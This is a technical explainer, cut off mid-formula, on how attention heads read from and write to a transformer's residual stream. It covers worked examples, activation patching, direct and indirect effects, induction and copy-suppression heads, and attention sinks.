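# Reading and writing by attention heads in the residual stream

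## How a transformer moves information between tokens

A transformer is the type of neural network used in large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's language models keep roughly the half of it that generates text from left to right. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know what each head contributes to an answer. They distinguish heads whose output changes the answer directly from heads whose output matters because later parts of the network use it. Both kinds use the same arithmetic, which takes a vector at one token and adds something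 to the vector at another.

### The residual stream

A transformer starts by looking up a vector of $d$ numbers, the embedding, for each token. Some models add a second vector for the token's position at this point; others bring position in later, inside the attention heads. From then on the network keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. After $L$ layers the stream at token $i$ is

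$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)} \right)$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is what the attention heads of layer $\ell$ added at that token, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is what the layer's other half, a small feed-forward network or MLP, added.

The name "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. The paper develops its theory on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so its findings about particular heads are now of historical interest. But the running sum is a property of the architecture, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, presents current language models in the same way.

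Throughout the literature, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector. Reading does not change the stream.

Layer normalisation complicates this. Before each read, the network copies the vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. The stream itself stays unscaled. (In the 2017 design, normalisation came after the addition and acted on the stream, so the formula above would not hold exactly; most current models normalise first.) Elhage and colleagues note that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division remains, and because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, how strongly a component picks up one piece of information depends somewhat on what else is in the stream.

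After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns a token's final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's residual stream. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" come from the vector at "in", so information from "Colosseum" must reach that vector to affect them.

### Within a token and between tokens

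The MLP cannot do this. In the original form, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still uses as its definition, it computes

$$\text{FFN}(x_i) = \max(0,\; x_i W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

with a hidden layer typically four times as wide as the stream. The weights are the same at every token and the input is one token's vector. If someone altered the vector at "Colosseum" just before an MLP, the output of that MLP at "in" would not change by a single digit.

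Attention is the only component of a transformer block that takes input from other tokens' streams, as Jurafsky and Martin note. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. This model predicts the next token from the present one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Adding MLPs but no attention would make the function from present token to prediction more elaborate, but the prediction would still depend only on the present token.

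In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Otherwise, the model could predict the next token during training just by attending to it. The vector at "Colosseum" is therefore the same whatever words follow.

Information can also move between tokens in several steps. Heads in earlier layers may have written something about the Colosseum into the stream at "is" before a head in layer 10 reads it. Jurafsky and Martin describe each token's stream as holding information about that token and about its neighbours, in different subspaces of the same vector. So a head that attends to "is" may take information that has nothing to do with the word "is".

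### One attention head, step by step

Call the token a head takes information from the source, $j$, and the token whose stream it adds to the destination, $i$, with $j \le i$. Write $x$ for the normalised copies that the head reads, as column vectors. The head first computes three vectors, the query at the destination and a key and a value at each source:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

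These are much shorter than the stream. In the 2017 model the stream had 512 entries and each of the three vectors had 64.

The head then scores each source by the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key, scaled by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because dot products of long vectors tend to be large (with independent entries of variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$), and large scores push the next step into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

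$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

In practice, a program computes scores for all pairs of tokens at once, then applies a causal mask, which sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity so that the softmax gives them a weight of zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses the usual names, calling the numbers before the softmax attention scores and those after it attention weights. The weights at all destinations form the head's attention pattern.

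Next the head mixes the values according to the weights, and an output matrix brings the mixture back to the width of the stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

Finally the network adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at the destination.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the 2017 model. Vaswani and colleagues described joining the vectors $r_i$ of all heads end to end, then multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and observed that the result is the same if each head multiplies its own vector by its own block and adds the product to the stream. The second method is less efficient to compute, but it lets us speak of "what this head wrote", because the layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs.

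### Where a head attends and what it writes

Substituting the steps into one another gives a head's output in two factors:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ through the scores $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The QK circuit therefore determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes, given where it attends.

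To justify treating the QK and OV circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern. In the second run the QK circuits have no effect, and each head is a linear function of the vectors it reads. If the model has no MLPs and the normalisation is also held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. With MLPs this is no longer true of the logits, but each head is still linear.

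This separation causes errors in the smallest models. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In both cases it attends from the present word back to "keep". What it writes depends only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in both places, including in the wrong phrase "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models.

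This independence holds only when the attention pattern is fixed, which it isn't in an ordinary run. The QK and OV circuits read the same residual streams, so a vector written by an earlier layer can change where a later head attends, what it takes from there, or both. Through the softmax, raising one source token's score also lowers the weights of all the others.

### An example with two sources

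Take the second token of a sequence as the destination. The mask leaves it two sources, the first token and itself. Let the streams have only two entries,

$$x_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

so that the first entry stands for content from token 1 and the second for content from token 2, and ignore normalisation. Say the queries and keys have length 4 and their dot products come to 4 for the first source and 0 for the second. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 2 and 0. The weights are

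$$A_{21} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88, \qquad A_{22} = \frac{1}{8.39} \approx 0.12$$

If $W_{OV}$ is the identity matrix, the head copies what it attends to:

$$h_2 = 0.88\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 0.12\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.88\\0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

and the stream at the second token goes from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.88, 1.12)$. Content from the first token has arrived at the second.

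Now keep the queries and keys and change only the OV matrix:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_2 = 0.88\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix} + 0.12\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

The attention pattern is unchanged, with 88% of the weight on the first token, but none of that token's vector reaches the second token, whose residual stream becomes $(0, 1.12)$.

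In this second case, the first token's key still affects how much the head writes, even though its value contributes nothing. If the first token's score fell from 2 to 0, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the head would write $(0, 0.5)$ instead of $(0, 0.12)$.

Every head's $W_{OV}$ matrix discards part of its input. In the 2017 model, the value vector has 64 entries and the stream has 512, so $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64 and sends at least 448 of the 512 dimensions to zero. Training determines which directions survive. Trained heads can also attend to a token while copying almost nothing from it. For example, Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which search the context for an earlier occurrence of the present token and copy the token that came after it. When there is no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the first token of the text and add almost nothing to the stream,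 because the value vector at such default positions is small.

### How long written information lasts

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector that a head writes in layer 3 is still a term of the sum in layer 30. Elhage and colleagues state that information in a subspace persists unless another layer actively deletes it. A layer deletes information by writing its negative. In the example, the copying head left $(0.88, 1.12)$ at the second token. A head in a later layer can delete the first entry if it attends only to that token and its OV matrix multiplies the first entry by $-1$ and drops the second. It writes $(-0.88, 0)$, and the stream becomes $(0, 1.12)$, the same vector that the head with the second OV matrix produced without transferring anything.

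Trained models may delete information from the residual stream to free up space, which is scarce. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads that attend mainly to the present token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, as a head that deletes information would. They called these findings hints, and noted that such components might delete only under certain conditions. Information that isn't deleted may also go unused, since a term can stay in the sum to the end without any later component, or the unembedding, reading the direction in which it lies.

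### Activation patching

The equations set out what a head can transfer. To find out what a part of a trained model contributes on a given prompt, researchers intervene on it, most often by activation patching: they copy an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure with the landmark example. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the second and, at one chosen place, overwrites the vector with the saved one. That place may be the residual stream at one layer and token, the output of one head, or the output of one MLP. The rest of the run continues from the altered vector, and the experimenter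 reads off the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". (Heimersheim and Nanda call the two prompts source and destination, and warn that the words have nothing to do with source and destination in attention.)

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". To compare places in the network, one expresses the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

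$$\text{restoration} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the full clean difference. Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and $-3$ on the corrupted one. A patch that raises it to 1.5 restores $4.5/6$, or 75%. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1.

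The restoration percentage can mislead even in this simple setting. A patch that breaks the model so that it favours neither city gives a logit difference of 0, and therefore a restoration of 50%, although it restores no information about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend also checking the logits of the individual answers. Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. If both ask for the city of a landmark, the components that establish that the answer should be a city work the same way in both runs, so patching won't reveal them.

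The procedure above copies clean vectors into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. It tests whether the patched vector is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising copies corrupted vectors into the clean run and tests whether the clean vector was necessary to keep that behaviour. The measure for noising is the share of the gap that the patch removes, $(LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}})/(LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}})$.

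Corrupting a component's output in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run can lead to different conclusions about whether the component matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and promotes "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Corrupting the head's output in the clean run breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. Restoring the head's output in the corrupted run does not bring the completion back, because the neuron receives "Nobel" together with a random word instead of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does bring it back, so only the neuron is sufficient. If two components can each supply the answer on their own, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting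 only one does no visible harm because the other still supplies the answer.

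## What it means for a head to read or to write

Every attention head reads from its source positions and adds a vector at its destination, so "reading head" and "writing head" don't refer to different mechanisms. A head must write to have any effect, and its output would be the same on every prompt if it didn't read. Researchers still use the two terms, but to draw two different distinctions.

The terms "read" and "write" can distinguish the two sides of a single head, its QK circuit and its OV circuit, or the roles that different heads have on a task. Examples of such roles are the name mover heads of GPT-2 Small, which copy a name from the prompt to the output, and the pointer and writer heads of vision-language models. "This head reads the subject" could therefore mean that the head attends to the subject or that its role is to turn information about the subject into an answer, and a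 head can do the first without doing the second.

### Direct and indirect effect

One can define the roles precisely because the final residual vector is a sum. Take a head that writes at the last token, and let $h$ be its output on the prompt of interest. Replace $h$ with $h'$, the same head's output on a comparison prompt, and let all later components run again on the changed stream. Write $b$ for the part of the last token's final vector that $h$ cannot affect, and $g(h)$ for the summed output of all later components at that token. Let $w$ be the unembedding's vector for the right answer minus its vector for the wrong one, and hold fixed the standard deviation $\sigma$ by which the last normalisation divides. The logit difference is then

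$$LD(h) = \frac{w \cdot \left(b + h + g(h)\right)}{\sigma}$$

and replacing $h$ with $h'$ changes it by

$$LD(h) - LD(h') = \underbrace{\frac{w \cdot (h - h')}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{w \cdot \left(g(h) - g(h')\right)}{\sigma}}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

The direct effect goes straight from the head through the unembedding. The indirect effect goes through later heads and MLPs that read what the head wrote. If $\sigma$ can also change, the two no longer add up exactly to the total effect.

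Here, a readout head is a head whose effect on a task is mainly direct, and a signal-writing head is one whose effect is mainly indirect. These are working labels, and the formula sets no cut-off between them. A head with a direct effect of 1.8 and an indirect effect of 0.2 is clearly a readout head, but one with effects of 1.0 and 0.8 is both. The two effects can also have opposite signs. A head with a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9 has a total effect of only 0.1, even though both effects are substantial.

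The labels also depend on the token. The model predicts the next token from the last token's stream alone, so a head's output at any earlier token has exactly zero direct effect on that prediction. It can affect the prediction only through a head in a later layer that attends to the earlier token. The same output may directly affect the model's prediction of the token that follows the earlier one.

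Claims about what a head reads also depend on which input is used for comparison. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model completed it with a number 88.1% of the time. When they gave head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6, counting from zero) the input it would receive if random noise were added to the prompt, that probability fell to 82.5%. When they gave it the input from a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. The head seems to help the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen, so changing its input has an effect when the comparison removes the number but not when it swaps one number for another.

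These terms are used differently in causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics they come from. The usual question there is how a change in the input reaches the output, with the head as an intermediate step, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe replacing one component's output as measuring the natural indirect effect *through* that component. In the formula above, the same quantity is the head's total effect, which includes the part that goes straight to the unembedding.

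### How one head's output changes another

When a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, it can do so through its query, its key or its value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be what the earlier head wrote at the later head's destination and source, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ the rest of the two streams. Leaving out the scaling, the later head's attention score is

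$$(e_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$$

The second term is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth needs both. All three change where the later head attends. V-composition changes what that head carries from there, through the term $W_{OV}\, p_j$.

Unlike Q- and K-composition, V-composition reduces to a single movement of information. If the earlier head has pattern $A'$ and matrix $W'_{OV}$, the two heads together act like one head with pattern $AA'$ and matrix $W_{OV}W'_{OV}$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back together move information from two tokens back. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues found that removing the terms that pass through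 two heads this way changed the loss little in their two-layer model, though they suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

A relay of this kind shows a limit of the role labels. Suppose one head copies "Colosseum" to the middle of a sentence and a second head copies it from there to the end. The first head affects the output only indirectly, so it counts as a signal-writing head. But it wrote content that eventually reaches the output, not a pointer to where a later head should attend. An indirect effect is therefore not enough to identify a pointer. One also has to know which of the later head's three inputs reads the vector.

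Elhage and colleagues estimated composition from the weights alone. For K-composition they took the size of the product of the two heads' matrices relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W'_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W'_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Their original diagram showed K-composition with just one first-layer head and no other composition of note. They later found a bug in the library that computed these norms. The corrected diagram still has that K-composition, but two of the second-layer heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

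### The induction circuit

The second-layer heads in that diagram are induction heads, and with the first-layer head that attends to the previous token they form the best-known example of K-composition. On a text of the form "A B … A", the steps are:

1. At B, the previous-token head attends to the A before it and writes "preceded by A" into B's stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from A. The key at B contains "preceded by A", so the score at B is high.
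3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B into the stream at the second A, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for B.

The text "S A B C A", where S is a special token that starts every text, illustrates this division of labour. In this example, each stream has one set of entries for its own token and another for the token before it, which the previous-token head fills in. The induction head gives a score of 4 where the previous-token entry at the source matches the token at the destination, and 0 elsewhere. At the last A, only B matches, because the token before it is A. B therefore gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+4) \approx 0.93$, and each of the other four sources gets about 0.02. If the head copies the token entries and the unembedding reads them with weight one, the logit of B exceeds that of C by about 0.91.

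Deleting the induction head's output reduces the difference from 0.91 to 0, because the last A's own stream favours neither B nor C. If we restore that output and instead delete what the previous-token head wrote at B, all five scores become 0, all weights become 0.2, and the induction head copies B and C equally, so the difference again falls from 0.91 to 0. The two heads have the same total effect, so an experiment that measures only total effects cannot distinguish them. The definitions do distinguish them here, because the induction head's effect is all direct and the previous-token head's is all indirect. The first distinction cannot replace the second, since both heads attend somewhere and copy the token they attend to.

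This account covers less than half of what induction heads do in a trained model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it in 2023 on a two-layer model without MLPs, where second-layer heads can have only direct effects because no layers follow them. They let only the routes named in the three steps carry information from the real text into two induction heads, and fed all other routes from an unrelated text. The minimal account scored 28.2% on a scale where 100% means the loss on every token stays the same and 0% means the result is as inaccurate as if the two heads did not matter.

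They then raised the figure by adding more routes. Some first-layer heads attend partly to their own token, and the induction heads read the output of those heads as well as the plain embedding. Including these routes brought the figure to 48.6%. Letting the match extend over up to three recent tokens instead of one brought it to 55.2%, which fits the extra first-layer head in the corrected diagram of Elhage and colleagues. Adding a second behaviour, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting, brought it to 73.5%. In parroting, one of the two heads raises the scores of earlier tokens simply because they occurred, without matching the tokens before them.

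Parroting, or repeating a single word, doesn't need the signal "preceded by A". The same induction head therefore depends much less on the previous-token head when parroting than when continuing a repeated phrase. Before the parroting routes were added, the account covered about 76% of the two heads' effect on tokens where induction helps, and about 46% where copying any earlier token helps (calculated from the effects that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report). So whether the previous-token head counts as a signal-writing head, and how strongly, depends on the task.

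### A head that lowers a score

A readout head can lower the logit of the token it attends to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, in *Copy Suppression*. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

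The head finds "love" by Q-composition. Its query comes from the stream at "and", where earlier components have already written their prediction. To check this in the weights, McDougall and colleagues set the query input to each vocabulary token's unembedding vector, the form a prediction takes in the stream. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the one for the same token. On the OV side, they computed how attending to each token changes the logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Both calculations use idealised inputs, so they also tested the head on real text. In 78.24% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

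They then removed all of the head's output except the part that lowers the score of the source token, and kept that part only for the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicted at the destination. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output distribution over a large sample of web text. McDougall and colleagues leave open when the suppression becomes active in different contexts, and how strongly.

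Most of the head's effect on the loss comes through its direct effect on the logits, so by the definition it is a readout head with a negative sign. It is awkward to describe in terms of reading and writing, because the content it fetches from "love" is of little use. The model had already predicted "love", and the head used that prediction to find the word.

The heads that first predicted "love" are harder to label. Suppose one of them directly raises the logit of "love" by 2.0, and the suppression head responds to its output by lowering that logit by 0.8. The first head then has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −0.8. It is mainly a readout head, but the later suppression head also reads its output.

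Suppression helps with "love and war" but hurts when the right answer is a word that has already occurred, which is why earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that consistently pushed the model towards the wrong answer. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), a reproducibility study, found that when the context contradicts a fact the model has learned, the heads that promote the factual answer do so through general copy suppression. They only lower the score of the word in the context, but on this task that makes them look like sources of factual knowledge.

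### A head that erases at its own token

A head that attends from a token to itself moves nothing between tokens, but it may erase what another head wrote at that token. In the earlier numerical example, a copying head wrote $(0.88, 0.12)$ at the second token, and a later head cancelled the first component by writing $(-0.88, 0)$.

Suppose this is the last token, the logit difference is the first entry of the final vector, and the comparison is with a head that writes nothing. The copying head has a direct effect of 0.88. If its output is deleted, however, the later head has nothing to erase and writes nothing, so the copying head also has an indirect effect of −0.88. Its total effect is zero, meaning that removing it does not change the logit difference. Someone who measured only direct effects would call it a readout head and overestimate its importance.

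The erasing head has a direct effect of −0.88 and no indirect effect, so the formula classifies it as a readout head, which is a poor description of a component that clears space. If the unembedding does not read the first entry, the erasing head has no direct effect either, and it matters only if a component between the copying and erasing heads, or after both, uses that entry. If a third head reads the entry before the erasure, then the copying head wrote a temporary signal, and its useful effect is the one through the third head. The definitions still give a number for every path, but one label per head no longer describes what happened.

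### A head that feeds an MLP

An MLP is also a later component, so any effect that passes through one is indirect. A head that brings "Colosseum" to the last token, where an MLP turns it into "Rome", therefore counts as a signal-writing head, while a head that copies "Rome" from the context to the last token counts as a readout head. Both move content needed for the answer, but only the readout head moves it in a form that the unembedding can already use.

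Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, traced a case of this in a two-layer model with one head per layer. They trained it to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. To find out what information a vector $z$ holds, they collected the inputs that produce nearly the same vector,

$$B = \{\, x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

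where $f(x)$ is the vector that input $x$ produces at the same place in the model, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ a small threshold. Whatever these inputs have in common is what the vector encodes. Because there are far too many inputs to try, they trained a second model to generate candidates and then checked the distance of each one.

The first head attends from the letter after the bar to its earlier occurrences. Its output at that letter's position encodes the letter clearly but the count only roughly. For an input with a count of 3, some inputs with a count of 4 gave closer vectors than other inputs with a count of 3. After the MLP, all the inputs within the threshold had a count of 3. The second layer's head then moves the count to the colon and drops most of the information about the letter's identity.

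Replacing the first head's output with its output on an input with a different count accounted for the whole change in the answer, and then replacing the second head's output added almost nothing. When the second head's output was replaced first, that replacement accounted for the whole change. The two heads therefore form a chain. The first is clearly a signal-writing head, because it writes at a token other than the last. For the second, the experiment measures only the total effect, without separating what goes directly to the unembedding from what goes through the following MLP.

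MLPs also make it hard to divide an effect between heads. For example, if a neuron outputs $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ and two heads supply $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the output is 1. Removing either head, or both, reduces it to 0, so each head has an indirect effect of 1, and so does the pair. Each head matters, but we can't say that each is responsible for half of the output.

Researchers often multiply a head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes, but this may not reveal a signal of this kind. Huang and colleagues argue that the method suits only components that affect the model's output directly, because a vector that a later component reads need not resemble any token.

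### Information from tokens a head does not attend to

A head's output can carry information about tokens it did not attend to, although the distinction between where a head attends and what it takes from there suggests otherwise. Huang and colleagues report that their method recovers this information. This is possible because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

Consider a head with two sources, a start token that is the same in every text and a letter. The start token has a score of 4. The letter has a score of 8 if it is "v" and 0 if it is anything else. When the letter is "c", the weights are

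$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.98 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{e^0}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.02$$

so the head writes almost exactly the value of the start token. When the letter is "v", the weights are the other way round. A diagram of the attention pattern for "c" would show the head fetching from a token that carries no information about the text. Yet a later component that finds the start token's value in the stream can use it as a sign that the letter is not "v". It cannot tell whether the letter is "c" or "k", since the head writes nearly the same vector for both.

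Direct and indirect effect remain well defined here, because they depend only on what the head wrote and which components read it. The first distinction breaks down because the QK circuit's selection of a source is itself the information. Replacing the value vector of the letter "c" with that of "v" would hardly change the head's output, but replacing only its key would make the head attend to the letter instead of the start token.

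## Evidence from attention patterns, weights and head outputs

Researchers can learn a lot about a head without intervening on it, by plotting its attention pattern, studying its weight matrices, or examining the vector it wrote. This takes little compute, since one ordinary run produces the patterns and outputs of every head. They often choose heads for further tests this way. But neither the pattern nor the output shows that the model uses what the head transfers.

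### Attention maps and the first token

An attention map shows a head's attention pattern as a grid, with a row for each destination, a column for each source and a darker cell for a larger weight. Researchers disagree about whether the dark cells show which sources the model's answer depends on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this dispute to 2019, before today's large language models. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused the model to fail.

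This can happen because an attention map shows only the attention weights, not what the OV circuit takes from each source. In the earlier example with two sources, a head put 88% of its attention weight on a token and took nothing from it.

Trained heads often do the same with the first token of the text, usually a special marker with no meaning of its own. The usual name for a token that attracts attention in this way is an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average over layers, and 83% in one layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of heads met this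 criterion. (They also write that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to this token, which is a stronger claim.)

Heads can attend strongly to a token while transferring little from it, partly because the softmax forces the weights to sum to one. A head with nothing to transfer must still attend somewhere. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest, so the head adds very little to the stream when it attends to the first token. On a text without apostrophes, an attention map of this head would show strong attention throughout despite the head's small output.

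The causal mask makes the first position suitable for this purpose. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, which never receives information from any other token.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how heads in Llama and Qwen models recognise the sink. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second layer writes enormous values into a few entries of the stream at a few tokens, including the first. These models normalise a vector by dividing it by its root mean square. For example, a stream with the four entries $(1000, 1, 2, -1)$ becomes about $(2, 0.002, 0.004, -0.002)$. If the small entries were $-2$, $1$ and $1$ instead, the result would be $(2, -0.004, 0.002, 0.002)$, which is almost the same. The sink's key therefore hardly varies between texts, and heads can learn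 queries that match it by default.

It is less clear whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing information between tokens so much that the tokens' vectors become too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. Removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input, which may account for part of the difference. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink on tasks where a head should do nothing unless a trigger appears. But Sun and colleagues suppressed sinks through design and training choices without making their language models worse, so the proof does not apply to language modelling in general.

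Not every sink is empty, either. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish a sink that lets a head do nothing from one that broadcasts, adding the same substantial vector at many destinations. Both appear in a map as the same dark column. If a sink receives a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

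$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If a head gives the sink a weight of 0.95, its output has length at most 0.1, and the other values have length at most 1, then the sink's value has length at most about 0.16. A head that concentrates its attention on a token with a long value vector is therefore writing something.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution did change the result. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives similar evidence from models that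 take audio and video as well as text, and describes the sink's value as a shared bias added at all tokens.

### Reading the weights

A head's weights describe what it would do on any input. Calculations on the copy-suppression head of GPT-2 Small, for example, compared the head's matrices with vectors for single tokens. But many heads read information that earlier layers have written, and that information has no entry in the vocabulary.

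*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a weight matrix into components that each respond to an interpretable feature of the stream. One of its examples is an induction circuit in GPT-2 Small (2019). In the example sentence, "John" occurs twice, the first time followed by "went". Head 4.11 attends from "went" to the "John" before it and writes into the stream at "went". Head 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "went". A query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name contribute most to this attention. Editing these components removed the induction pattern entirely.

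This is K-composition, with the signal described as "preceded by a name". The textbook account would describe it more narrowly, as "preceded by John". The edit shows that the attention pattern depends on these components in this example, but it doesn't show how much the model's answer depends on the pattern.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the direct effect of a head in comparison with a head that writes nothing. If the head writes $h$ at the last token, it is

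$$\text{DLA}(h) = \frac{w \cdot h}{\sigma}$$

with $w$ and $\sigma$ as in the earlier formula for the direct effect.

The head's output is a sum over sources, so one can split the attribution further. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use this to find heads that retrieve facts from long texts. If $u_y$ is the unembedding's vector for the right answer, source $j$ contributes

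$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\, u_y \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j$$

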